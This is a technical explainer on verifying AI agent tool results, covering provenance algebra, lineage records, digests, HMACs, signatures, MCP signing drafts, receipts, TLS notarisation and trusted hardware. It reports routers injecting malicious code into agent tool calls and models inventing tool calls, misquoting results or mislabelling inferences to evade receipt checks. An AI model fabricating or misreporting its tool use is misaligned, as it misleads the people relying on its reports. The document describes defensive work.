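ledger 1 duplicated:   2⊗14.3 + 1⊗10.5 + (1·1)⊗17.0 = 56.1
```

Deleting the rate row also leaves 24.8, because the dollar amount can't count without it.

Under fault B, the last term becomes (x3·r)⊗19.0. An investigator who sees 19.0 instead of the expected 17.0 can look up rows x3 and r and find the wrong rate in r. The database multiplies the rate by the dollar amount before it records the result, so the expression contains neither number, and correcting the rate means repeating the multiplication.

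Under fault C, the symbols in the expression would point to rows in the test database. Under fault A, a host that received the expression along with the figure could detect that the amounts don't add up to 48.1, unless the gateway had also changed 17.0 to 23.3.

### Reducing the expression to a trust label

The same expression can carry trust levels. Suppose that the company rates its ledgers "high" and the outside rate service "low". For joint use, the lower level applies, so high·low = low. Replacing the symbols gives:

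```
high⊗14.3 + high⊗10.5 + low⊗17.0  =  high⊗24.8 + low⊗17.0
```

A reader who accepts only highly trusted data gets 24.8 million, and a reader who accepts both levels gets 41.8 million. Amsterdamer and colleagues do the same with security clearances. In one of their examples, someone cleared for top-secret data gets a total of 70, while someone cleared only for secret data gets 40.

Labels alone are not enough for this, because the algebra would confuse different totals. Two highly trusted amounts of 10 should make 20. But "high or high" is simply "high", so the rules also allow this:

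```
high⊗10 + high⊗10 = (high + high)⊗10 = high⊗10
```

The total could then be 10 or 20. Amsterdamer and colleagues solve this by keeping a count with each label, so that two rows with the same label still count as two.

To show the model a single trust label for the whole figure, a host has to reduce the expression further. Applying the semiring's addition to the three labels would give "high", because addition treats them as alternatives and keeps the highest. That would be misleading here, since the total uses all three amounts. A cautious designer would use the label of the least trusted contributor, which is "low", but the algebra doesn't require this. Another designer might report that 41 per cent of the figure depends on a source with low trust.

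The label "low" omits the 24.8 million that doesn't depend on the rate service. It also doesn't identify the doubtful source. With the amounts, someone could calculate that revenue passes the bonus threshold of 43 million only if the rate is above 0.91:

(43 − 24.8) / 20.0 = 0.91

An accountant would know from that calculation exactly what to check before the agent pays. The label, however, would be "low" whether the rate was correct or wrong, and even if the doubtful source had contributed only ten thousand euros. A total with thousands of entries will often include at least one from a weak source, so the cautious rule may label nearly every total "low".

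A result's label can be more precise when the query only checks whether a total meets a condition. Sen and colleagues study queries that select groups by their totals, such as "regions with revenue above 43 million". They consider which rows might be present or absent, and combine the cases in which the condition holds. They have added this method to ProvSQL, a system that tracks provenance in an ordinary database.

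Under fault B, the total is 43.8 million, and removing any row brings it below 43. The condition therefore depends on x1·x2·x3·r, and the label is "low" because all four rows are necessary. The condition "above 20 million" is different, because any two ledgers are enough, provided that the rate is available for the third:

```
x1·x2 + x1·x3·r + x2·x3·r
```

The first alternative uses only highly trusted ledgers, so the label is "high". This makes sense as long as the third ledger can't contribute a negative amount, because then even a badly wrong rate could not push revenue below 20 million. A single label on the number 41.8 can't be right for both questions.

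### Shortening a long lineage

The revenue expression is short because each ledger holds one total for the region. If ledger 3 instead held 1,000 dollar invoices, the expression would need a term for each, and r would appear in every one. School algebra allows a shorter form:

```
(y1·r)⊗a1 + ... + (y1000·r)⊗a1000  =  r·(y1⊗a1 + ... + y1000⊗a1000)
```

This reduces 2,000 symbols to 1,001. The saving can be much greater when a query joins tables. If each of 100 rows in one table matches each of 100 rows in another, the long form has 10,000 products, while the factorised form, (a1 + ... + a100)·(b1 + ... + b100), has 200 symbols. Dan Olteanu and Jakub Závodný developed factorised forms for query results. Factorising loses no information, but it saves little when the terms have no symbols in common.

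Christopher Ré and Dan Suciu proposed approximate lineage for databases in which each row has a probability of being correct. Their method keeps only the most important ways of reaching an answer, while keeping later calculations close to the full result. A similar method for a revenue total would keep only the largest invoices. An auditor could still explain most of the total, but could no longer conclude that a row missing from the record had played no part.

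A third option is to list datasets instead of rows, as OpenLineage does. Its *Subset Definition Facets* can also record the condition that selected the rows, such as "region is North and quarter is 2026-Q3". Anyone with access to the table can use the condition to find the rows again, until someone edits the table.

| Short form | What remains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Factorised expression | every row and how it combines with others | nothing |
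| Approximate lineage | the most important rows, and roughly correct answers | minor contributors |
| Dataset and condition | a way to find the rows while the table stays the same | the rows and amounts |
| List of datasets | the tables and the database they belong to | the rows, amounts and selection |

For the revenue figure, the list of datasets is enough to reveal fault C. The list also includes the rate service, but it doesn't show how much of the total the service affects. A factorised expression would show that it affects 17.0 million.

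Column lineage can also become long. In an older OpenLineage format for Spark, each output column lists every column that the query uses for joining, filtering or sorting. With 80 output columns and 20 such inputs, that makes 1,600 links, whereas the newer format lists the 20 inputs once. The choice of format could affect whether column lineage is stored, because Google Cloud's service skips the column information in any message with more than 1,500 column links, according to its *Integrate with OpenLineage* page. Someone who later reads the stored lineage might see only tables, even though the original event included columns.

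### Where tracking stops

Tracking often stops at an external API, an interface through which one program requests data from another. If the revenue tool fetches the exchange rate with a web request, software that monitors only the database records the three ledgers but not the rate. The event above includes the rate service because the tool's developer added it. For a job that sums values from an API, Obuchowski and colleagues' new facet can record the operation as "sum()" without naming an upstream dataset. This shows that data came from outside, but not where the API's operator got it. Under fault B, explaining why the rate was 0.95 would require the operator's records.

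Ordinary program code can also hide the calculation. Suppose the tool reads the three ledgers with separate queries and adds the amounts in Python. The database then records three reads, but not the addition or the currency conversion. Lineage software can assume that everything the program read affected everything it returned. This is safe but imprecise, because the software would also list a fourth ledger that the program read but did not use.

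Lineage can be incomplete even when the query is visible, because the software has to interpret every construct in SQL. OpenLineage 1.53.0 fixed several cases in which its SQL parser had missed tables that appeared only in a subquery, a smaller query inside the main one. A short list of inputs may therefore mean that the value had few inputs or that the parser missed some.

Lineage can also be lost when a language model rewrites the data. If the model reads the three ledger amounts and writes "about 42 million euros, mostly from the euro ledgers", software has no query from which to derive the links. The cautious record lists everything in the model's context as a possible input. Under the rule that a statement takes the label of its least trusted contributor, one unreliable web page in the context then lowers the label of every later statement, even those unrelated to the page.

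The model may also have drawn on its training data, which the host doesn't have. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 95 publications on the origins of language models' data and concludes that models can't currently trace their output back to those sources. Training stores information in the model's numerical parameters, without a link to the original documents. The host can record which ledger amounts the model read, but this doesn't establish that the model used them to write its sentence.

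## How do hashes and signatures show that a tool result was altered?

PROV and lineage records can't reliably reveal fault A, because a gateway that changes 41.8 to 48.1 can also rewrite a record that travels with the figure. To make the change detectable, the server can send a short check value with the result, which can be a digest, a message authentication code or a signature, depending on who needs to check it.

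### Digests

A hash function turns data of any length into a short output of fixed length, the digest. SHA-256 reads the data in blocks and mixes each block into a running state of 256 bits. The final state is the digest, which programs usually write as 64 hexadecimal characters. A small change to the data gives a completely different digest. The developer xkumakichi (2026), in *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)*, gives the example of a word without and with quotation marks:

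```
hello      2cf24dba...
"hello"    5aa762ae...
```

Nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same full SHA-256 digest. But some older software kept only 16 of the digest's 64 characters, and xkumakichi warns that an attacker could then find two texts that match in about 2³² (four billion) attempts.

If the host obtains the digest by a route that the gateway doesn't control, such as a log that the server publishes, it can hash the result it received and compare. A digest that travels beside the data is much weaker, because anyone can compute a new one:

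```
server sends:     41.8   SHA-256(41.8)
gateway sends:    48.1   SHA-256(48.1)
host computes:           SHA-256(48.1)    match
```

This digest would still catch a gateway with a bug that changed the figure and forwarded the old digest.

### Message authentication codes

A message authentication code adds a secret key, which the server and the host share in advance. The usual construction, HMAC, applies a hash function H twice to a message m:

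```
HMAC(key, m) = H( (key ⊕ c1) ‖ H( (key ⊕ c2) ‖ m ) )
```

The sign ‖ joins two pieces of data, and ⊕ combines the key bit by bit with a fixed constant. Hashing the key and the message only once, as H(key ‖ m), would be unsafe with SHA-256. The digest is the function's complete final state, so an attacker could continue hashing from it and compute a valid code for a longer message without knowing the key. The outer hash prevents this.

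The host repeats the calculation on the result it received. The gateway doesn't have the key, so it can't produce the code for 48.1. If the code matches, the server must have made it, because only the host and the server have the key and the host didn't make the code. An outside auditor can't draw the same conclusion, since the host could have written 48.1 and computed the code itself.

### Signatures

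Signing uses a private key, and checking the signature uses the matching public key. Ed25519, a common signature method, works with points on an elliptic curve. Adding two of these points gives another point on the curve, and multiplying a fixed point *B* by a number *a* means adding together *a* copies of *B*. Computers do this quickly, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from the result to *a*.

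```
private key:   a
public key:    A = a·B

to sign m:     derive a secret number r from m and the private key
               R = r·B
               k = H(R ‖ A ‖ m)
               S = r + k·a
signature:     R and S

to check:      S·B = R + k·A
```

The check works because S·B = (r + k·a)·B = r·B + k·(a·B) = R + k·A. (The method keeps only the remainder of S after division by a large fixed number, which doesn't affect the equation.) If the gateway replaces 41.8 with 48.1, the host computes a different k and the two sides are no longer equal. The gateway would need the private key a to make a valid signature for the altered result.

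| Check value | Who can make it | Who can check it | What a match shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digest | anyone | anyone with a trusted copy of the digest | the data is the same as when someone computed the digest |
| HMAC | holders of the shared key | holders of the shared key | a holder of the key made the code for this data |
| Signature | holder of the private key | anyone with the public key | the holder of the private key signed this data |

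The public key has to reach the host separately from the result. Otherwise the gateway could sign 48.1 with its own key and send the matching public key with the result. In *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, Farley (2026) says verifiers must not accept a key from inside the message unless a trusted outside source confirms it. Farley calls a signature checked with an unconfirmed key "strictly worse than no signature at all" because it gives false assurance.

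### Canonicalisation

Hash functions work on bytes, and JSON allows many ways to write the same data:

```json
{"revenue_eur_millions": 41.80, "region": "North"}
{"region":"North","revenue_eur_millions":41.8}
```

The two texts have the same meaning but different digests, because the field order, the spaces and the final zero differ. Such differences can make an unaltered result look altered. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026), a proposal for signing MCP messages, gives the example of the number 1.0, which JavaScript writes as `1` and Python as `1.0`. A server written in Python might sign ledger 3's amount as `20.0`. If a host written in JavaScript read the message and wrote it out again before checking the signature, it would hash `20` and report tampering.

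Canonicalisation rewrites data into one fixed byte form before hashing. RFC 8785, published in 2020, does this for JSON by sorting the fields by name, removing spaces between elements, shortening escape sequences and writing numbers as JavaScript does. It turns both lines above into the second one.

The server and the host must also agree on what to hash. The MCP result in the running example contains the figure twice, once as text and once as a structured value. xkumakichi specifies that software should hash text exactly as written and structured values in canonical form. The text copy, `{"revenue_eur_millions": 41.8}`, contains a space that the canonical form lacks, so the two copies have different digests. Canonicalisation also doesn't convert units, so 41.8 million and 41,800,000 remain different values.

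### HTTP fields, and TLS on both sides of a gateway

Remote MCP servers usually communicate over HTTP, which has standard fields for digests and signatures. RFC 9530 (2024) defines `Content-Digest`, a header that contains a hash of the message body. It also defines `Repr-Digest`, which contains a hash of the complete version of a resource and is useful when a message carries only part of a file. Both digests have the weakness described above, because a gateway can replace the header along with the body.

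RFC 9421, also from 2024, adds signatures. The sender chooses which parts of a message to sign. To include the body, it puts the body's hash in `Content-Digest` and signs that header. A signed reply from the revenue server could contain these headers, with ellipses for the long values:

```
Content-Digest: sha-256=:...:
Signature-Input: sig1=("@status" "content-digest" "content-digest";req);
                 created=1791192602;keyid="revenue-key-1"
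Signature: sig1=:...:
```

`Signature-Input` lists the signed parts, the time and the name of the key. The item ending in `;req` is the digest of the request that this response answers. The signature needs to cover that digest because the result contains only 41.8, without the region or the quarter. If the signature covered only the response, the gateway could change the request from North to South and pass on the server's signed answer for South. The host would then receive the wrong region's revenue with a valid signature.

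`Content-Digest` covers the body exactly as the server sent it, so the parties don't need canonicalisation. But a gateway that changes even the spacing invalidates the signature. These headers also don't exist for local MCP servers that communicate with the host over standard input and output.

TLS, the encryption behind secure web addresses, keeps data secret and detects changes only between the two ends of one connection, so it doesn't replace a signature. With a gateway in the path, the data crosses two connections, one from the server to the gateway and another from the gateway to the host. Under fault A, the gateway decrypts 41.8, changes it to 48.1 and encrypts the new figure for the host. TLS detects no error on either connection because the change happened between them.

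### Fault A with and without a server signature

| What the server adds to 41.8 | What the gateway does | What the host finds |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | changes the figure | no error |
| a digest | changes the figure and the digest | the digest matches |
| an HMAC, with a key shared only with the host | changes the figure | the code doesn't match |
| a signature | changes the figure | the signature is invalid |
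| a signature, but the host also accepts unsigned results | changes the figure and removes the signature | no error |

The last row shows why the host needs a fixed rule requiring a signature on every result from this server. Without that rule, the gateway can remove the signature and make the result look like it came from an ordinary server that never signs.

An invalid signature shows that the server did not sign this message. It doesn't show whether 41.8 is the right figure, or whether the cause was an attack, a bug or a company filter that removed a field on purpose. The safest response is to withhold the bonus payment and request the figure again over a route that bypasses the gateway.

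The server must sign the result before it reaches the gateway. If the gateway signs it instead, the altered value, 48.1, will have a valid signature. The host must verify the signature before shortening or reformatting the result, because the signature won't match the new text.

### How often do intermediaries alter traffic?

The best measurements concern a different intermediary, the API router, which sits between the host and the company that runs the language model and offers several companies' models through one address. Liu and colleagues examined 28 paid and 400 free routers in *Your Agent Is Mine* (2026) and found that 1 paid and 8 free ones inserted malicious code into tool calls, according to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* (2026). A short test would miss two of the routers they found, one that began only after 50 requests and another that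 targeted sessions that ran commands without asking the user.

Attackers can also compromise a router whose operator is honest. Help Net Security describes a March 2026 incident in which attackers inserted code into LiteLLM, a well-known router, and gained access to every request and response in the affected systems.

*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 such services, called relays, with harmless requests for code and setup instructions. The researchers screened 3,332 responses and confirmed no malicious insertion, although four relays returned tool calls that the request had disabled in the first round of tests. The two studies are consistent, because if 9 in 428 services insert code, a random sample of 20 would contain none of them about 65 per cent of the time. However, the 20 services were not a random sample, and an attacker had little reason to act,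 because the requests contained no valuable credentials and the researchers never ran the returned commands.

The altered messages in Liu and colleagues' study were tool calls going from the model to the host, whereas fault A changes a tool result going from the tool to the host. The study therefore shows that some intermediaries alter agent traffic, but not how often fault A occurs. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) also points out that the study's counts cover the routers but not what agents did with the altered messages.

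Routers can also alter the revenue figure after the host has checked the server's signature. The host sends the figure to the model as part of the context, and that request may go through a router. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the router can read every tool input and output. It could change 41.8 to 48.1, and the host's log would still contain a valid signature and the right figure while the model worked with the wrong one. Detecting this would require a further check by the company that runs the model, or a direct connection to it.

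### MCPS: signing the message

Developers have proposed several signature formats for agents in 2026, including MCPS, Acta and XAIP, which are all individual Internet-Drafts. Anyone can post such a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, and it expires after six months unless its author renews it. The IETF has not endorsed any of the three. Its tracker lists no publication stream for the March 2026 version of Sharif's MCPS draft and gives the status as "I-D Exists", which means only that the draft has been posted. The August revision lists "Standards Track" as the status its author intends, while the intended status of Acta and XAIP is only informational.

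MCPS signs whole MCP messages in both directions. The sender first puts the message into canonical form and hashes it. It then signs a small object that contains this hash and three other values:

```
message_hash = SHA-256(canonical form of the message)

signed object = { message_hash, nonce, passport_id, timestamp }
```

The nonce is a random value that the sender uses only once. Together with the timestamp, it prevents replay, in which someone resends an old signed message. Suppose the gateway kept the signed result for the third quarter and presented it in January as the fourth quarter's revenue. The signature would be genuine, but the host would reject the message because it was too old. The default age limit is five minutes, plus one minute to allow for differences between clocks. If the gateway resent a message within that time, the host would recognise the repeated nonce.

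The passport identifies the sender by linking a public key to a name and a web address, and a "trust authority" signs it. Any organisation can run its own authority, so a company could issue passports for its internal tools. A server can also sign its own passport, but Sharif gives self-signed passports the lowest trust level, which counts as no verification.

MCPS meets the worked example's requirements for fault A. The server's signature covers the result, and the host's signature covers the request, so the server can also detect a gateway that changes North to South. The message includes the number that links a response to its request, which stops the gateway from swapping two responses.

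Software that doesn't support MCPS ignores the draft's extra field, so a company can introduce signatures gradually. During that period, if a host accepts both signed and unsigned messages, an attacker can remove the signatures, as the table shows. The draft has the two sides sign a record of the security features they agreed on so that they can detect this downgrade, but each side must still require a minimum level of security.

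### Acta and XAIP: signing a decision or a summary

Farley's format, Acta, records access decisions. Before a tool call goes ahead, a program checks it against the company's policy and signs the outcome. For the revenue tool, the main part of the receipt could be:

```json
{
  "type": "protectmcp:decision",
  "tool_name": "revenue_by_region",
  "decision": "allow",
  "policy_digest": "sha256:...",
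  "issued_at": "2026-10-05T09:30:00Z",
  "issuer_id": "sb:issuer:..."
}
```

This shows that the policy allowed the call, but not that the tool ran or what it returned. Farley warns readers not to treat an "allow" receipt as evidence of either. The receipt would be the same whether the result was 41.8, 48.1, 43.8 or 39.6.

An optional field, `payload_digest`, can hold the hash of a tool's output. Whether it helps detect fault A depends on where the signing program runs. The program would hash 41.8 if it ran next to the tool server, so the host could detect the change, but it would hash the already altered 48.1 if it ran next to the host. The field can also include a preview of the output's first 256 characters, which would contain the whole revenue result, although the draft includes an instruction to developers to keep sensitive content out of receipts.

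Acta can link receipts by storing in each one the hash of the receipt before it. Deleting a receipt from the middle breaks the chain, but deleting the most recent ones leaves no gap. An operator could therefore drop a recent receipt, such as one for a disputed bonus payment, without detection. Preventing this requires a signed count of the receipts, stored where the operator can't change it.

XAIP does record results. Its signature covers ten fields, including the tool's name, hashes of the input and the result, whether the call succeeded, how long it took and when it ended. However, the agent that made the call signs the receipt. The party that gave the agent its task can sign too, but the tool server doesn't. Under fault A, the agent receives 48.1, hashes it and signs the hash, so the receipt is valid but describes the wrong figure. A second signature doesn't help if the party that assigned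 the task relies on the same figure. xkumakichi notes that two signatures don't establish that a record is true, or that the signers observed the call independently.

An XAIP receipt could still help an investigator if the server keeps a hash of what it sent, computed the same way, to compare with the receipt's.

Hashing a result also doesn't guarantee that it stays private. Someone who has the receipt and knows the result's format can hash all 10,000 possible figures from 0.0 to 999.9 million and find the one that matches.

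| Draft | Who signs | Signed content | Signature under fault A |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCPS | the sender of each message, including the tool server | hash of the whole message, nonce, passport and time | invalid |
| Acta, access decision | the program that applies the policy | tool name, decision, policy and time | valid, but says nothing about the result |
| XAIP | the agent, and optionally whoever gave it the task | hashes of input and result, tool name, success, duration and time | valid for 48.1 |

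### Receipts for results that a model invents

The model can also introduce a false figure by reporting a tool call that never took place or misquoting the result of a real one. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, a system in which the host makes a receipt for every call to catch such errors.

When the revenue tool returns 41.8, the host stores a receipt with an identifier, the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, the time, a count of results and some key facts, such as the figure itself. The host protects the receipt with an HMAC whose key never enters the model's context. The model receives the tool's output and the receipt's identifier. In its answer, it labels each claim by type, such as a direct tool output, an inference, an outside source or a report that nothing was found, and cites the receipt for claims from a tool. The host then looks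 up the receipt, checks its HMAC and compares the claim with the stored count and facts.

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 artificial scenarios in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. He left 600 correct and inserted one error into each of the other 1,200, using six kinds of error 200 times each.

| Inserted error | Example for the revenue agent | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Invented tool call | cites a revenue query that never ran | 94.2% |
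| False report of no results | "no revenue found" | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact | reports 48.1 instead of 41.8 | 89.1% |
| Wrong count | reports four ledgers instead of three | 87.6% |
| Inference presented as fact | "demand is falling" | 82.3% |
| Invented source | cites a web page it never fetched | 78.4% |

The system wrongly flagged 4 per cent of correct scenarios and added about 12 milliseconds to each response. The best alternative tested, a classifier that looks for signs of fabrication in the response, detected 68 per cent of the errors and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of correct scenarios.

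Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91 per cent, which matches the average of his separate rates for the four languages. But the rates in the table for each kind of error average 87 per cent. Each kind has the same number of cases, so that average should equal the overall rate.

The test also favours the method because Basu inserted many of the errors by changing a count, a name or a price, which the receipts store. A real model might instead describe a correct figure in a misleading way, which he acknowledges a receipt may not catch. The method depends on the model labelling its claims, which Claude models did about 92 per cent of the time and open-weight models about 85 per cent. NabaOS treats an answer without labels as having no evidence, but a model that falsely labelled its inferences as tool outputs could evade part of the check.

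The HMAC adds less protection than the paper's emphasis on it suggests. The host creates, stores and checks the receipts, and the model can't write to that store, so looking up the identifier in an ordinary list would already expose an invented call. The HMAC helps if someone alters the stored receipts, but the paper's formula leaves out the key facts and the count, even though the HMAC covers the count according to the text. If the software follows the formula, someone could change a stored value from 41.8 to 48.1 without invalidating the receipt.

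These receipts, like any record that only the host makes, don't reveal fault A. The receipt contains 48.1 and the model reports 48.1, so NabaOS marks the claim as verified.

### The ZeroClaw implementation

ZeroClaw, a program for running AI agents, uses a simpler version of Basu's design. According to ZeroClaw Labs' *Tool Receipts*, it computes an HMAC over the tool's name, the arguments, the result and the time, which takes less than a millisecond. It adds the code to the result that the model reads:

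```
[receipt: zc-receipt-<time>-<code>]
```

The HMAC matters more here because the model can write text in the same format as a receipt. It can copy a receipt from its context, but it can't make a valid one for a call that never took place. A copied receipt can still accompany a wrong statement, such as "revenue was 48.1 million" next to the genuine receipt for 41.8 million. The program has to compare the statement with the original result to catch this error, which a user who sees only the answer and the receipt can't do.

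ZeroClaw creates the key when the program starts and keeps it only in memory, so it can't check old receipts after a restart. All conversations in the same running program share the key, and outsiders can't verify receipts because they don't have it. ZeroClaw Labs says it plans to add a permanent database of receipts. The current version is therefore suited to catching a model's fabrications while the agent is running, but not to an audit months later.

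### Faults B and C with a valid signature

The revenue tool signs 43.8 under fault B and 39.6 under fault C, and the host receives exactly what the server sent. The hash matches, the nonce is new, the timestamp is recent and the key belongs to the right server, so a correct implementation of MCPS accepts either result, and NabaOS would too. Basu found that 1.3 per cent of the claims with his highest trust rating were wrong, mostly because the tool's own output contained an error.

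If the server includes the rate and the database name in the signed result, the gateway can't change them unnoticed. But the signature doesn't show that either one is correct, as with a signed PROV bundle. Stronger evidence about the rate would have to come from the rate service itself, for example as a signature that the revenue tool passes on.

A server signature does help after a fault of this kind. If the agent pays the bonus because of the 43.8, the company can prove to an outsider that the tool's operator sent that figure, so the operator can't blame the gateway.

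## How can an agent check the source without trusting the tool?

The revenue tool signs its output after reading the ledgers and the exchange rate, so its signature shows what it sent but not what it read. Under fault B, the tool's operator could blame the rate service for the 0.95, and the rate service's operator could reply that the service had sent 0.85. The tool's signature can't settle the dispute, because the tool could have signed either rate.

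To check the source without trusting the tool, the host needs evidence from upstream of the tool. The rate service can sign its own data, a second party can witness the connection between the tool and the service, a processor can certify which code the tool ran, or a log can preserve what each party stated at the time. These methods differ in whom the host must trust, what the source has to do and how much overhead the proof adds.

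### Data that the source signs

If the rate service signs each rate together with the currencies and the date, the tool can copy the signed statement into its result:

```json
{
  "statement": { "from": "USD", "to": "EUR", "rate": 0.85, "date": "2026-10-05" },
  "key_id": "rate-service-2026",
  "signature": "..."
}
```

The host checks the signature with the rate service's public key, which it must not take from the tool. The date prevents the tool from passing on an old rate with a genuine signature.

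Suppose each ledger system also signs its total for the region and the quarter. The host then has four signed numbers and can repeat the calculation without relying on the tool's arithmetic. It would also notice fault A, because the signed numbers don't give 48.1.

Under fault B, the signature on 0.95 is valid, which shows the error came from the rate service, not the tool. Under fault C, the test database doesn't have the live ledgers' private key, so its totals have no valid signature and the host can reject them. This protection doesn't work if developers created the test database by copying the live system along with its key.

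### One row from a signed table

A ledger system can't sign a separate total for every query a tool might send. It could instead sign one digest of its whole table each night. But if the tool returns a single row, the host can't recompute the digest without all the other rows, which may be numerous or confidential.

A Merkle tree solves this problem for single rows. The ledger system hashes each row, joins the digests in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until one digest, the root, remains. It signs only the root. In a table of eight rows, numbered 0 to 7, the tool can prove that row 7 belongs to the table by sending the row and three digests:

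```
sent with the row:   d6, d45, d0123

d7    = H(row 7)
d67   = H(d6 ‖ d7)
d4567 = H(d45 ‖ d67)
root  = H(d0123 ‖ d4567)
```

Here d45 is the digest of rows 4 and 5, and d0123 is the digest of the first four rows. The host computes the root and compares it with the signed one. If the tool had changed the row, the two roots would differ.

The proof for a table of n rows needs about log₂(n) digests, because doubling the table adds only one. For a million rows, that is 20 digests, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

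The tree only contains proofs for individual rows, so it can't prove a total. If ledger 3's total of 20.0 million dollars is the sum of 1,000 invoices, the tool has to send every invoice with its proof, and the host has to add them up. The tool could still leave out one large invoice, and the proofs for the other 999 would remain valid.

Sorting the table by region and quarter closes that gap. The host can then check that the invoices occupy consecutive positions and that the rows on either side belong to another region or quarter. Alternatively, the ledger system could include a subtotal in every node of the tree, which would make sums provable too. Either way, the ledger system has to structure the data for such queries before it signs.

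### A witness to the TLS connection

Many sources don't sign their data, but most web services use TLS. TLS lets the tool verify that it is talking to the real rate service, but the tool can't use it to prove to anyone else what the service sent. As with an HMAC, both ends hold the same keys, so the tool could write "0.85" into a transcript and compute a valid authentication code for it. *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026), by TLSNotary, the project behind one remedy, compares such a transcript to a screenshot, which anyone can edit.

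The remedy is to have a second party, the notary, take part in the session while it runs. TLSNotary (2025) traces its protocol to a post that Dan Smidt wrote on a Bitcoin forum in 2013. In the current version, the tool and the notary jointly act as one end of the connection. With the elliptic-curve arithmetic used for signatures, where *B* is a fixed point, they split the secret like this:

```
rate service:    secret q, public point Q = q·B
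tool:            secret t
notary:          secret n

sent to the rate service:     T = t·B + n·B = (t + n)·B

rate service computes:        q·T
tool computes:                t·Q
notary computes:              n·Q

t·Q + n·Q = (t + n)·Q = q·T
```

The session keys derive from q·T. The rate service can compute q·T directly, but the tool and the notary each have only one of the two parts that add up to it. TLSNotary's *Notarization Phase* explains how they derive the keys through a joint computation that doesn't reveal either party's share to the other. The rate service needs no changes, because it receives an ordinary TLS connection.

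While the session runs, the tool can't produce a valid server message alone. It has to commit to the encrypted response before it gets the full key, so it can't later change a rate of 0.95 to 0.85. It then decrypts the response and can reveal only parts of the session, such as the rate, while hiding the password or API key in its request. A zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement without revealing the data behind it, shows that the revealed parts match the recorded session.

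The host can avoid trusting a third party by acting as the notary itself. An auditor who was not in the session has to rely on the notary's signed statement. The notary could have colluded with the tool's operator to invent the whole session, so the two should be independent. Requiring statements from several notaries makes collusion harder.

TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) describes a faster mode in which the notary forwards and records the encrypted traffic, while the tool holds the full keys and later proves what the traffic contained. This proof is sound only if the notary reached the real server, and an attacker who hijacked the connection between them could redirect it to a fake one. The rate service also receives the request from the notary's address, which it may block if that address is in a data centre.

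### What a TLS proof costs

TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) gives these average times for a 1 KB request and a 2 KB response. The joint computation is called MPC (multi-party computation) mode, which is unrelated to MCP.

| Connection | MPC mode | Proxy mode |
|---|---|---|
| Cable | 14.5 s | 1.6 s |
| Mobile 5G | 10.4 s | 1.6 s |
| Fibre | 3.6 s | 1.0 s |

Before the TLS session begins, MPC mode uploads about 30 MB, or about 15,000 times the size of the response. The upload takes about 52 seconds at 5 megabits per second and about one second at a gigabit. MPC mode also needs about 40 rounds of messages, so distance slows it down. With a network delay of 200 milliseconds, it took 13.3 seconds, compared with 6.2 seconds in proxy mode.

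A revenue tool in a data centre would usually have a fast connection, so the fibre times are the best guide. The figures come from the project's own tests, which ran each case ten times on a simulated network and a powerful desktop computer. An exchange rate also takes less work to prove than private data, because nobody needs to hide it. TLSNotary's *The full-reveal fast path* (2026) explains that the tool can skip the zero-knowledge proof of the response if it may reveal the whole response.

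TLSNotary is not finished. As of May 2026, PSE, the Ethereum Foundation group that develops it, planned a production release for the second half of the year, and its roadmap listed support for TLS 1.3, the newest version of TLS, as paused. Checking a source that accepts only TLS 1.3 would require another protocol. Brave's *Commitments and zero-knowledge attestations over TLS 1.3* presents one, called DiStefano.

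In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) built a trading agent that produces one of these proofs for each decision. They found that TLS proofs usually took less than three times as long as direct calls, and they give a range of two to five times. Their design guards against a dishonest host but assumes that the services it calls behave correctly. In the revenue example, the tool server is the untrusted party. A proof of the host's call to the tool would only confirm what the tool returned, so the proof has to cover the tool's own connections to the ledgers and the rate service.

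Checking the source is harder when an agent uses an intermediary. *TrustedARI* (2026) considers a routing service that assembles requests on an agent's behalf. It reviews notary protocols and concludes that they would show the service the unencrypted data, fail to support requests built from several fields, or require computationally demanding proofs over the entire exchange.

### What a TLS proof shows about the faults

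Under fault B, a TLS proof shows that the named rate service returned 0.95 in response to this request. The rate service can't deny it, as long as whoever judges the dispute trusts the notary.

Fault C is harder to cover. The ledgers would need a web interface, because the proofs that Grigor and colleagues use apply to HTTPS. If the live and test databases have different addresses and certificates, the proof shows which one the tool read. If one certificate covers both addresses, the host has to find the database name in the revealed request or response to tell them apart.

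A TLS proof also covers only the data that the source sent, so the tool might receive the right ledger amounts and still add them wrongly. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes a single proof that the data came from a particular server and that a particular program computed the output from it. Grigor and colleagues estimate that general cryptographic proofs of a computation take 100 to 10,000 times the computing resources of the computation itself. The host could more easily check the revenue figure by repeating the sum. The combined proof would be worth the extra computation if the total came from thousands of invoices that the host had no right to see.

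### Code in a sealed part of the processor

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated area of a processor with encrypted memory, whose contents the machine's operator can't normally read or change. When a program loads into the TEE, the processor hashes its code to produce a digest called the measurement. The processor then signs an attestation that contains the measurement, and anyone can check the signature against the chip manufacturer's published keys.

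If the revenue tool ran in a TEE, the host could compare the tool's measurement with that of a version an auditor had reviewed. A match would show that the program converts the dollar ledger once and passes on the rate it received. The rate service would not have to do anything, and the delay would be small. Grigor and colleagues estimate that relaying a request through a TEE takes about as long as making it directly, and they recommend this approach for public data such as price feeds.

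The TEE is faster, but it handles the unencrypted request and response, including any password. TLSNotary's *Where does your trust live?* (2026) discusses Peer, a payment service that moved from TLS proofs to a TEE on Amazon's cloud and cut its checks from about thirty seconds to under one. TLSNotary admits it is not neutral and notes that the thirty seconds came from an older implementation. It also suggests running the notary inside a TEE, where the notary would still handle only encrypted data and its operator couldn't sign an invented session alone.

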